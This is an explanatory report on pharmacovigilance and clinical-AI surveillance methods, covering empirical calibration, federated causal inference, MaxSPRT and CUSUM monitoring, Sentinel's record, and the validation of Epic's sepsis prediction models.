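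Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested empirical calibration on simulated patients, where they knew the true effect. With one confounder missing from the records, ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 31 per cent of the time. Calibration raised this to between 79 and 91 per cent when the missing confounder also affected the controls, but only to 36 per cent when it did not. Calibration therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls, but outside a simulation nobody can check directly whether they share a confounder that is missing from the records.

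A control can also be invalid because the drug does affect it. Invalid controls widen the spread of apparent errors and make real harms harder to detect. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a model that allows for some invalid controls. In simulations, the model detected real effects more often than the standard method.

### Seventeen depression treatments in four databases

The duloxetine comparison comes from *Improving reproducibility*, the most ambitious test of these tools. The paper shares several authors with the reply to the critics. It compared 17 depression treatments, including psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy, for 22 outcomes in four American insurance databases. Comparing every treatment with every other for each outcome in each database would give 17 × 16 × 22 × 4 = 23,936 estimates. The paper skipped any comparison with fewer than 2,500 people in either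 group, which left 17,718. It used active comparators and propensity scores throughout, and calibrated the results with 52 negative control outcomes and up to 156 positive controls made from the negative ones.

They published all 17,718 of their estimates, whatever the results. They also collected 59,196 estimates from the abstracts of other observational studies. More than 80 per cent of those were statistically significant, and the number of estimates dropped sharply just short of the significance threshold, probably because researchers or journals had left many non-significant results unpublished. Their own estimates showed no such drop.

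The results passed several checks. If treatment A is riskier than B, and B is riskier than C, A should be riskier than C, and this held for 722 of 755 such sets (96 per cent). As described earlier, calibration also improved agreement between databases, raising the share of comparisons with a low I² from 58 to 83 per cent, though part of this improvement may come only from the wider confidence intervals that calibration usually produces.

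The researchers also compared their results with five findings from randomised trials. Trials assign treatments by chance, so even unrecorded differences between patients tend to balance out. The database results matched four of the findings but not the fifth, that bupropion causes fewer sexual side effects than fluoxetine, paroxetine and sertraline. Three of the databases showed a higher risk with bupropion than with sertraline or fluoxetine. Even after calibration, people starting bupropion in the largest database had 1.43 times the rate of decreased libido of people starting sertraline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.89).

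The likely explanation is that doctors choose bupropion for patients who already have sexual problems or worry about them. Clinical guidelines suggest it for people who have had sexual side effects on another antidepressant. The researchers excluded everyone with an earlier diagnosis of the outcome, but they could not exclude people whose problem was not recorded in the insurance claims.

A short calculation shows how this could reverse the result. If an unrecorded problem multiplies the risk of the outcome by R, and affects a share p₁ of one group and p₀ of the other, then approximately

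observed ratio = true ratio × (1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

Suppose bupropion really lowers the rate of diagnosis to 0.7 times that of sertraline. Suppose also that 40 per cent of people starting bupropion have an unrecorded sexual problem, against 10 per cent of those starting sertraline, and that having one makes a later diagnosis six times as likely. The observed ratio is then 0.7 × 3.0 / 1.5 = 1.4. These shares are invented, but any database where doctors followed the same advice would show a similar error.

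The negative controls did not remove the error, presumably because doctors don't choose an antidepressant on the basis of ingrown nails or astigmatism. In their reply to critics, Schuemie and colleagues had said that poorly matched controls would most likely make calibration too cautious, but for bupropion it was not cautious enough. The agreement between databases made things worse, because a regulator without the trials might have found three matching results persuasive. All the databases held American insurance claims, so they were not independent tests of how American doctors choose antidepressants.

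### Estimating the effect for one hospital's patients

Even an unconfounded average across sites may not apply to a particular hospital. Federated causal inference methods estimate a treatment's effect from records held at several sites, often for a chosen target population.

Suppose a drug causes one extra bleed per 100 patients under 75 and six per 100 older patients. At one hospital, the source, 20 per cent of patients are older, so the average is two extra bleeds per 100. At the target hospital, 60 per cent are older. The density ratio is a group's share of patients at the target divided by its share at the source, which is 60/20 = 3 for older patients and 40/80 = 0.5 for younger ones. If the source hospital weights its patients by these ratios, its average becomes four extra bleeds per 100, the right figure for the target. The source needs only a summary of the target's patients to calculate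 the weights. But if the source has very few older patients, each gets a large weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

The calculation also assumes that older patients respond to the drug in the same way at both hospitals, which is called the transportability assumption. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) traces the modern theory of transportability to work by Pearl and Bareinboim from 2011. In their approach, researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark where the two populations differ. A set of rules then either produces a formula for carrying the result from one population to the other or proves that no such formula exists. Both the formula and the proof depend on the diagram being correct and including every relevant difference.

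*Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (Cao and Yang, 2025) distinguishes a strict version of the assumption from a weaker one. The strict version requires similar patients to have the same average outcomes at both hospitals, both with and without the treatment. The weaker version requires only the treatment's effect to be the same, so one hospital can have a higher death rate overall. The weaker version seems more believable for real hospitals, but it gives less precise estimates when the strict one is true.

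Some sites will not meet even the weaker version, so several methods give less weight to sites that do not fit. *Federated Adaptive Causal Estimation (FACE) of Target Treatment Effects* (2021) starts from the target's own data and uses the data to set how much each other site contributes. The sites share summary statistics only once. FACE's developers used it to compare the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines in five regions of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FACE reduced standard errors by 26 to 67 per cent compared with traditional methods.

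Cao and Yang's method can remove a site altogether:

1. It estimates the effect from the target's own patients.
2. It repeats the estimate with each other site's data added, and gives a site less weight the further it moves the answer.
3. It drops sites whose weight falls below a threshold, which it chooses to balance bias against precision.

In simulations with three sites, the method gave more precise results than the target's data alone when the other sites fitted. When only one of them fitted, the confidence intervals were still valid and were shorter than those from the target's data alone. When neither fitted, the method performed about as well as the target's data alone. Cao and Yang then applied it to 404 intensive care patients in four American hospitals to test whether vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, affect the risk of dying in hospital. The target hospital had 158 patients.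 The method kept one of the other three hospitals, and the standard error of the risk ratio fell from 0.32 to 0.22. The new estimate was 0.97, with an interval of 0.54 to 1.39, so the drugs might still have greatly reduced or increased the risk of death.

Guo and colleagues warn that transportability may not hold in practice. They add that choosing sites by looking at the data adds uncertainty, which the published intervals do not always include.

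### A confounder that nobody recorded

Methods that check whether other sites fit the target do not protect against a bias that those sites share with the target. Cao and Yang adjusted for eight characteristics, including age, temperature and blood tests of kidney function, but not blood pressure. Doctors give vasopressors mainly to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, and these patients are more likely to die whatever the treatment. If two hospitals both prescribe this way, their results may match because they are wrong in the same way. Another method in the survey, RIFL, looks for the answer that matches most sites, but for bupropion most databases had the wrong answer.

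Better computation doesn't remove confounding either. Guo and colleagues describe a method called FedECA that almost exactly matched a pooled analysis of pancreatic cancer patients in three countries, but it would also have reproduced any confounding in that analysis.

No method can supply data on a confounder that nobody recorded. Most of the methods in the survey assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patients would have fared anyway. Researchers cannot prove this from the data. Some instead use an instrumental variable, something that influences which treatment a patient gets but affects the outcome only through that treatment. This could be which of two doctors happened to be on duty, if the doctors differ only in their choice of drug. Guo and colleagues call the assumptions behind this approach strong and largely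 untestable.

Analysts can at least calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain a result, as in the bupropion example, though Guo and colleagues consider such sensitivity analysis underdeveloped for federated methods. If a plausible confounder could explain the result, the network needs a randomised trial or better records. It could ask its sites to note why a doctor chose one drug over another, or why a hospital used an AI system for some patients and not for others. Staff would have to record these reasons when the choice is made, because the coordinating centre cannot work them out later from the totals.

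## How does a network notice a problem as data accumulate, and how often has it worked?

A monitoring network repeats its analysis every week or month as new patients arrive, to find harms early. Each repeat increases the overall risk of a false alarm from random variation.

Suppose a network compares an AI system's misses before and after an update, and raises an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the update changed nothing, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the network tests at ten evenly spaced points, each time using all the data collected by then, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent, and with fifty points it is about 32 per cent. If the network went on testing forever, it would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

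It could avoid this by testing only once, at the end, but patients might be harmed in the meantime. Sequential tests instead use a stricter threshold at each look, so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole period stays at 5 per cent. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes each look as "spending" part of the permitted 5 per cent, in proportion to how much of the expected data has arrived.

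### The test that vaccine monitors use

The Vaccine Safety Datalink made weekly checks of new vaccines routine in 2005. Each site sent only five to ten variables a week, such as how many people had received a vaccine and how many of them had a particular illness, by age and sex (Davis 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*).

The researchers began with the sequential probability ratio test, which comes from industrial quality control. It compares how well the counts fit with no extra risk and with one particular increase that the analysts have chosen in advance. For one new childhood vaccine, the test gave opposite results depending on whether they had chosen a 20 per cent increase or a doubling.

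Suppose there are 120 cases where the network expected 100. The test calculates O × ln(R) − E × (R − 1), where O is the number of cases observed, E is the number expected and R is the relative risk being tested. A positive result favours an increase of that size over no effect, and a negative result does the reverse. The result is +1.9 for R = 1.2 and −16.8 for R = 2. Both are correct, since 120 is much closer to 100 than to the 200 cases expected if the risk had doubled, but somebody who had tested only for a doubling might conclude that the vaccine was safe.

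Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It uses whichever increase fits the data best, which is simply O/E:

log-likelihood ratio = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E), or zero if O is no larger than E

The network raises a signal when this ratio passes a critical value. To find that value, analysts can simulate the whole monitoring period many times for a harmless vaccine, record the highest ratio in each simulation, and choose a value that only 5 per cent of these highest ratios exceed. They must first decide how long monitoring will last and estimate how many cases to expect. Sequential tests also assume that the data from earlier analyses do not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, so late insurance claims or corrected records can make the calculation inaccurate.

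*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes an early trial of MaxSPRT on old records from about eight million insured Americans. According to that review, the test found the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two drugs used as negative controls.

MaxSPRT protects against chance but not against confounding or poor records. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* (Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of bruised toes after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. The previous year's rate predicted 3.4 cases in the four weeks after vaccination, but there were 14. The log-likelihood ratio was 9.12, far above the critical value of 1.73, although nobody believes the vaccine bruises toes. When the researchers compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times, the rate after vaccination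 was only 1.07 times as high, and there was no signal.

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* measured how often such false alarms occur. The researchers checked the same vaccine every month for nine months against 93 negative controls. An ideal method would raise an alarm for about 5 per cent of them.

| Correction | Comparison with the previous year | Comparison of patients with themselves |
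|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Empirical calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, correcting for bias helped more than correcting for repeated looks at the data, but the network needed both corrections. They made little difference in the self-controlled design because it already had little bias.

Methods that raise fewer false alarms usually miss more harms. Schuemie and colleagues planned to measure how many months each method took to detect 80 per cent of a set of simulated harms. Almost no method reached 80 per cent in any database during the study, so they lowered the target to 50 per cent.

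### A chart that adds up the evidence

A vaccine that causes seizures probably does so from the first dose, but an AI system may work well for two years and then deteriorate after an update. A test that uses all the data since the start will dilute the bad weeks with two good years. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, suits this problem better because long periods of earlier good performance have little effect on it. Some hospitals have begun to use these charts to monitor AI that reads scans.

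Take the sepsis alert that misses 20 per cent of cases, and suppose the network wants to know if the odds of a miss double, from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.50, which is a miss rate of one in three. For each new case, the chart adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be if the odds had doubled:

- A miss adds ln(0.333/0.20) = 0.51.
- A catch adds ln(0.667/0.80) = −0.18.

If nothing has changed, the average step is 0.20 × 0.51 − 0.80 × 0.18 = −0.044, so the sum drifts down. If the odds have doubled, the average step is 0.333 × 0.51 − 0.667 × 0.18 = +0.049, and it drifts up. (Both averages use the unrounded steps.) Whenever the sum falls below zero, the chart resets it to zero, so a long run of good results cannot build up a reserve that hides a later failure:

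new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + step)

The risk-adjusted version allows for some patients being harder to diagnose than others. A statistical model estimates the chance p of a miss for each patient, and the steps become

miss: ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)); catch: −ln(1 − p + Rp)

where R is the increase in odds that the chart looks for, in this case 2.

| Expected chance of a miss | Step for a miss | Step for a catch |
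|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| 20% | +0.51 | −0.18 |
| 50% | +0.29 | −0.41 |

Missing an easy case therefore counts for more than missing a hard one. A hospital that starts to treat harder cases will not trigger an alarm for that reason alone, provided the model rates those cases as hard.

The network raises a signal when the sum reaches a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. These are approximate averages for the alert with a 20 per cent miss rate:

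| Threshold | Cases between false alarms | Cases needed to detect doubled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 540 | 47 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 68 |
| 5 | 4,400 | 88 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 109 |

The chart works well across sites because the steps can be added together. Each hospital can calculate the steps for its own patients and send the coordinating centre one total a week.

### Fifty charts or one

The network still has to decide whether to watch its hospitals separately or together. If it tests each of fifty hospitals once at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent.

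CUSUM charts have the same problem. If each of the fifty hospitals has ten sepsis cases a month and the threshold is 4, a hospital's own chart takes about seven months to detect doubled odds, and the fifty charts together produce a false alarm roughly every three months. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces the false alarms to about one every two years, but detection then takes about eleven months.

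A single chart for the whole network receives 500 cases a month. If a faulty update doubles the odds of a miss everywhere, the chart will reach a threshold of 4 in about four days. But if the fault affects only one hospital, the average step changes from −0.044 to −0.042. The sum still drifts down, so the chart will almost never detect the fault. The sum drifts up only when the fault affects at least 24 of the fifty hospitals.

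It seems best to run both kinds of chart, with a lower threshold for the combined chart than for each hospital's own. The network can add charts for groups of hospitals that are likely to fail together, such as those with the same scanner or software version. Each extra chart brings more false alarms, so the network should choose only a few groups, and do so in advance.

### Searching for harms that nobody named

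The tests so far need somebody to choose an outcome, whereas tree-based scanning searches thousands of diagnoses at once. It arranges them in a tree, where a broad branch such as diseases of the nervous system divides into narrower ones such as seizures, and these divide into individual codes. For every branch, the software compares the number of cases after people take a drug to the number expected, and it finds the branch with the strongest evidence of an excess. To account for making so many comparisons, it then simulates thousands of datasets in which the drug has no effect and checks how often the strongest branch in them looks at least as extreme. Because the software tests broad branches as well as single codes, it can find a harm that doctors have recorded under several codes.

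The FDA tried this in 2022 with TreeScan, a free program, on three drugs that each had at least 25,000 new users. The analysis left out cancers and pregnancy outcomes. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the alerts for semaglutide included nausea, constipation, obesity and sleep apnoea, which are either known side effects or conditions that people taking the drug often already have. One alert for erenumab, a migraine drug, concerned disease of the blood vessels in the brain. Staff reviewed the affected patients' histories and thought the drug was unlikely to be responsible.

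The FDA then made the method a routine part of its monitoring. By December 2025 the agency had used it to screen eight products, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies.

### A vaccine problem that the weekly checks caught

The best-documented success of near-real-time monitoring involves MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The FDA licensed it in September 2005, and the government's vaccine advisers soon recommended it over separate injections of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and the chickenpox vaccine.

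In trials before approval, 21.5 per cent of toddlers had a high fever after MMRV, compared with 14.9 per cent after the separate injections. Fever can cause seizures in young children, but only 4,497 toddlers in those trials received MMRV, according to CDC's *Policy Recommendations for Use of Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella (MMRV) Vaccine*. At the rate researchers later measured, the vaccine would have caused about two extra seizures among them, too few for the trials to detect.

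*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Vaccine Safety Datalink began weekly MaxSPRT checks in 2007 for six outcomes after MMRV, including seizures. The Datalink compared the number of seizures in the 42 days after vaccination with the number expected from its records for 2000 to 2006. The comparison produced a signal after about 43,000 doses, given between February 2006 and August 2007.

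The researchers then investigated and found that the seizures clustered seven to ten days after vaccination, when measles vaccines are known to cause fever. On 27 February 2008 the team told the advisers that nine in 10,000 toddlers had had a fever-related seizure in that period after MMRV, compared with four in 10,000 after the separate injections. The advisers withdrew their preference for MMRV at the same meeting, according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*.

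The finding held up when the number of MMRV recipients roughly doubled, to 83,107. The risk of a seizure seven to ten days after MMRV was 1.98 times as high as after the separate injections (95 per cent confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. Klein and colleagues also read the charts of 451 children whose records showed a seizure and confirmed 94 per cent of the seizures. Comparing vaccinated children with themselves at other times gave nearly the same result, so differences between the two groups of children probably do not explain it. The CDC later advised giving children under four the separate injections for their first dose unless their parents prefer MMRV.

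This was a success, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The trials had already suggested what to look for, a seizure usually brings a child to hospital, and the extra cases all came within four days. Even so, the warning reached the advisers almost two and a half years after the vaccine's approval, when a manufacturing problem had already interrupted its supply.

Most of the Datalink's early signals were false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviews three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes, in a population of 9.2 million. Of the ten signals, one, evidently the MMRV signal, led to a change in national policy, and the other nine were spurious. If each of the 25 to 35 comparisons had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, chance alone would have produced only one or two. The other causes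 included inaccurate background rates, changes in coding, unsuitable comparison groups and wrong diagnoses in the records. Some of these were preventable, and the team has corrected them.

Weekly checks can also reassure. After doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in people who had received a new meningitis vaccine, the Datalink found no increase. The numbers were still small, but Davis says the result helped vaccination continue while researchers planned a larger study.

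Successes like MMRV are rare in the history of drug safety. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9 per cent rested on epidemiological data, and in most of those cases the data were used to assess a signal that had first appeared elsewhere, such as in a trial or a doctor's report.

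### Sentinel's record from 2022 to 2024

Sentinel, too, has mostly been used to answer questions that come from outside it. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used Sentinel's main analysis system for studies of 12 drugs, which it had planned when it approved the drugs. For seven, it was still checking whether enough people had started taking the drug. One final study was under way, and four were complete or closed. One of these four examined serious infections in people taking ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, and the FDA decided that the existing warning was adequate.

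The FDA also used Sentinel to evaluate 11 signals that appeared after approval, covering 18 safety concerns. One was the case of low blood sugar in an infant described earlier. Another began in 2019, when data from a pregnancy registry suggested that modafinil and a related drug for sleep disorders might cause heart defects in babies. Sentinel found no association with heart defects, and later found none with other birth defects.

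The FDA investigated two alerts from open-ended screening as possible new signals, but closed both before full evaluation because the available information did not justify going further. Most of the other alerts matched what the trials had already shown. These results do not show that the method fails, since they would be expected if the drugs had no large unknown harms. But the FDA has not yet acted on a harm discovered through this screening.

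In all, the FDA carried out 86 studies through Sentinel in those three years. They contributed to four drug label changes and one product withdrawal, and in 17 studies the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. The FDA reports that Sentinel has completed 784 analyses since 2016 and contributed to 12 label changes and the same withdrawal. Label changes are a poor measure of Sentinel's value, because a study that clears a useful drug also helps patients.

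### Missing measurements, not missing people

Before the FDA can require a company to study a drug's safety after approval, it has to decide whether Sentinel could answer the question instead. When the answer is no, the agency records why. The Sentinel Operations Center counted the reasons for 2022 to 2024, leaving out concerns about pregnancy:

| Reason Sentinel could not answer the question | Safety concerns |
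|---|---|
| No structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Available codes could not identify the condition well enough | 43 |
| Nobody had validated a set of codes for the condition | 25 |
| The information was in free text, such as doctors' notes | 25 |
| Patients' records did not cover a long enough period | 25 |
| The study needed a link to another data source | 21 |
| Records did not show over-the-counter medicines | 9 |
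| Too few patients | 3 |
| Too little data from hospital stays | 2 |
| The software could not run the analysis | 1 |

One concern can appear in several rows, but more patients with the same kind of record would still have helped with very few of these questions. An insurance claim shows that a patient had a blood test but usually not the result, and adding another hundred million claims doesn't change that.

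The accuracy required in identifying cases also matters. Eight of the concerns involved progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers had already validated a method for finding it in insurance claims, and about 90 per cent of the cases the method identified were real. The FDA still judged this too imprecise for its purpose, and wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed specifically for patients with multiple sclerosis.

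The figure of three probably understates how often there are too few patients. The FDA makes most of these judgements when it approves a drug, before anyone knows how many people will take it, and for seven of the 12 planned studies it was still unclear whether there would be enough users. A shortage of patients may ease as more people take the drug, but waiting won't supply laboratory results that never enter the database. A network should therefore find out what its sites record before it pays to recruit more sites.

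The problem has lasted for years. For 2016 to 2021, the previous edition of the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* already listed the lack of clinical data among the main reasons. At the December 2025 meeting, drug companies told the FDA that they expected Sentinel to be able to answer more questions as it matured.

The FDA has responded by building a second network that links insurance claims to electronic health records, including laboratory results and some doctors' notes. It covers more than 25 million people, far fewer than the main database, so it will be too small for some studies of rare harms. The FDA can also use its detailed records to check whether a confounder missing from the claims could explain a result in a larger study.

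## What changes when the thing being watched is an AI system?

Sentinel can count the people who took a drug because pharmacies record every prescription they fill. There is often no such record of an AI system's use, and unlike a tablet, a system with the same name can differ from one hospital to the next.

Hospitals that use the same vendor's sepsis alert may be running different models. Epic Systems supplies a sepsis model with its record software, which 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems use, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model, and more than 100 organisations were still using version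 1. All four health systems in the study had adjusted version 2 to their own past patients before switching it on, so two hospitals that both report using version 2 may have models that score the same patient differently.

Each hospital also chooses the score that triggers an alert. It can run the model silently, so that scores are calculated but nobody sees them. Staff who do see the alerts can ignore them. If a system writes text, such as draft clinical notes, a hospital can change the output by rewording the prompt, without a new version from the vendor.

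### What each site would have to log

A network needs to log at least eight pieces of information about each use of an AI system. HL7, which publishes the main standards for exchanging health records, has drafted *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to recording AI involvement in FHIR, its current format. The table compares the eight pieces of information with HL7's draft.

| What to log | Why a network needs it | Where it goes in HL7's guide |
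|---|---|---|
| System and version | To keep results from different versions apart | Optional record of the AI system |
| Configuration (threshold, local training, prompt) | To tell a local setting from a fault in the product | Optional record of settings and prompts |
| Summary of the inputs | To notice missing or late data | Optional links to the inputs |
| Output | To calculate accuracy, including at other thresholds | The health record itself, with a compulsory AI label |
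| Whether anybody saw it | To separate silent use from real use | No specific field |
| What the user did | To tell a bad alert from an ignored one | Partly: the human reviewer's identity and role |
| Outcome, and how staff established it | To judge whether the output was right | Elsewhere in the patient's record |
| Times of the output, the response and the outcome | To establish what came first | Optional time of AI use |

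The site has to log the patients the system did not flag as well as those it did. Otherwise nobody can calculate how many cases the system missed.

The compulsory label shows only that AI influenced a record. HL7 acknowledges that a hospital can trace a faulty model's output only if it has also kept the optional details, so a monitoring network should require its members to keep them. In one of the guide's examples, an AI system analyses a patient's laboratory results and the doctor discusses the analysis with the patient, but the hospital keeps only the final report, so the output that influenced the doctor is lost. A silent score that never enters the patient's record would not even leave a label.

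Two more general standards were not yet final in June 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. EN 18229-1, a European draft, covers logging for monitoring after a product's release, including events that the organisation using the system should watch, according to VDE, a German standards body. MedLog, the proposal mentioned earlier to log every use of a medical AI system, is closer to what a hospital network needs.

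Other formats supply parts of the log. *AI Act Compliance Within the MyHealth@EU Framework* proposes adding the software name, model name and a statement about human involvement to HL7's clinical documents. *SMART* describes a model's data in terms of OMOP concepts, but it documents the model once and does not record each use.

Existing networks hold much of the information about patients. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* found 23 national networks of American health records, most of which use a common data model. Sentinel's tables, for example, cover diagnoses, procedures and deaths, but none of the tables described earlier records what an algorithm showed a doctor. A network could add a table for AI use and link it to the others by patient and time.

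The summary of inputs may give the earliest warning. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation that were not retrained or adjusted during the study. In all four, predicted risks drifted away from actual ones, often before the systems became noticeably worse at ranking patients. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, whereas outcomes took time to reach the records. The decline was also more closely associated with changes in data and workflow than with changes in the patients. Four systems in one organisation are a small sample, but sites can count missing inputs with little effort and share the counts without waiting for outcomes.

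### One sepsis alert in many hospitals

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18 per cent), but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated with antibiotics in time.

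Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more cases. Raising the threshold would not change the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared version 1 of the Epic sepsis model across nine hospitals in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from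 other problems in very sick patients. Published AUCs for version 1 ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have reliably predicted the model's performance on its own patients from a single published study.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because version 2 is a different kind of model and performs better. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each site analysed its own patients' data without sharing it, so the study was in effect a small distributed network. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one where the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

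| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

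Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, but its performance still varied a great deal. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital, which would explain its lower AUC at the two sites with only specialist referral hospitals.

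The last row of the table affects what the AUCs mean. Version 2 needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in the first hour, so the study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood result. At Michigan, this removed nearly a third of the cases. The AUCs alone would not show a network that the model had given those patients no usable warning.

The unit of analysis also changes the result. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a typical patient had 93 predictions at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for Michigan when each patient counted once, but 0.75 when each prediction counted separately and was judged by whether sepsis began within 12 hours. The share of alarms that were right fell from 13 to 3 per cent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*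 found that results also vary substantially with the definition of sepsis. A coordinating centre has to settle both choices in the program it sends out, or the sites will report figures it cannot compare.

### When success looks like failure

Unlike a drug, an AI alert makes predictions that doctors act on. Suppose an alert flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 would deteriorate without the alert. Doctors respond, and treatment prevents 40 of those 60 from deteriorating. The alert misses another 20 patients who deteriorate.

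| | Without the alert | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 40 | 80 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Other patients who don't | 880 | 880 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 60% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 75% | 50% |

The alert has prevented half of all deteriorations, but its apparent precision has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a hospital flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, arranges extra follow-up and so prevents the readmission. A network that ranked hospitals by measured precision would put the hospital with the best treatment last. A cumulative sum chart of false alarms could signal a fault when doctors had learned to use the alert well.

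In simulations by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the alert prompted doctors to treat an extra 16 patients in every 100. Measured sensitivity was then wrong by about 40 per cent of its true value and measured precision by about 65 per cent, although the model itself had not changed. They propose adding the prevented cases back:

true precision = measured precision + (deteriorations prevented / patients flagged)

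In the example this gives 20 + 40 = 60 per cent. In practice nobody can count the prevented cases directly, so analysts have to estimate them:

deteriorations prevented = (effect of treatment × patients treated) after the alert's introduction − (effect of treatment × patients treated) before it

Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk of deteriorating by 50 percentage points, and doctors treated 30 patients in 1,000 before the alert was introduced and 110 in 1,000 afterwards. The alert then prevented 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 30 = 40 deteriorations. If the analysts wrongly believed that treatment lowered the risk by only 25 points, they would count 20 prevented cases and put the precision at 40 per cent. The correction therefore needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect, free of the confounding described earlier. Ansari and colleagues also limit the method to systems that make one yes-or-no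 prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts, which excludes a score that changes every 15 minutes.

If the system works only through its alerts, it does not change what happens to patients it does not flag, so the network can track how often those patients deteriorate without correcting the figure. In the example, the rate was 20 in 900 in both columns of the table. A rise would suggest that the system was missing more cases, although sicker patients could also cause one.

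The opposite error is more dangerous, because a harmful system can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy for advanced cancer only to the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the people it would have helped.

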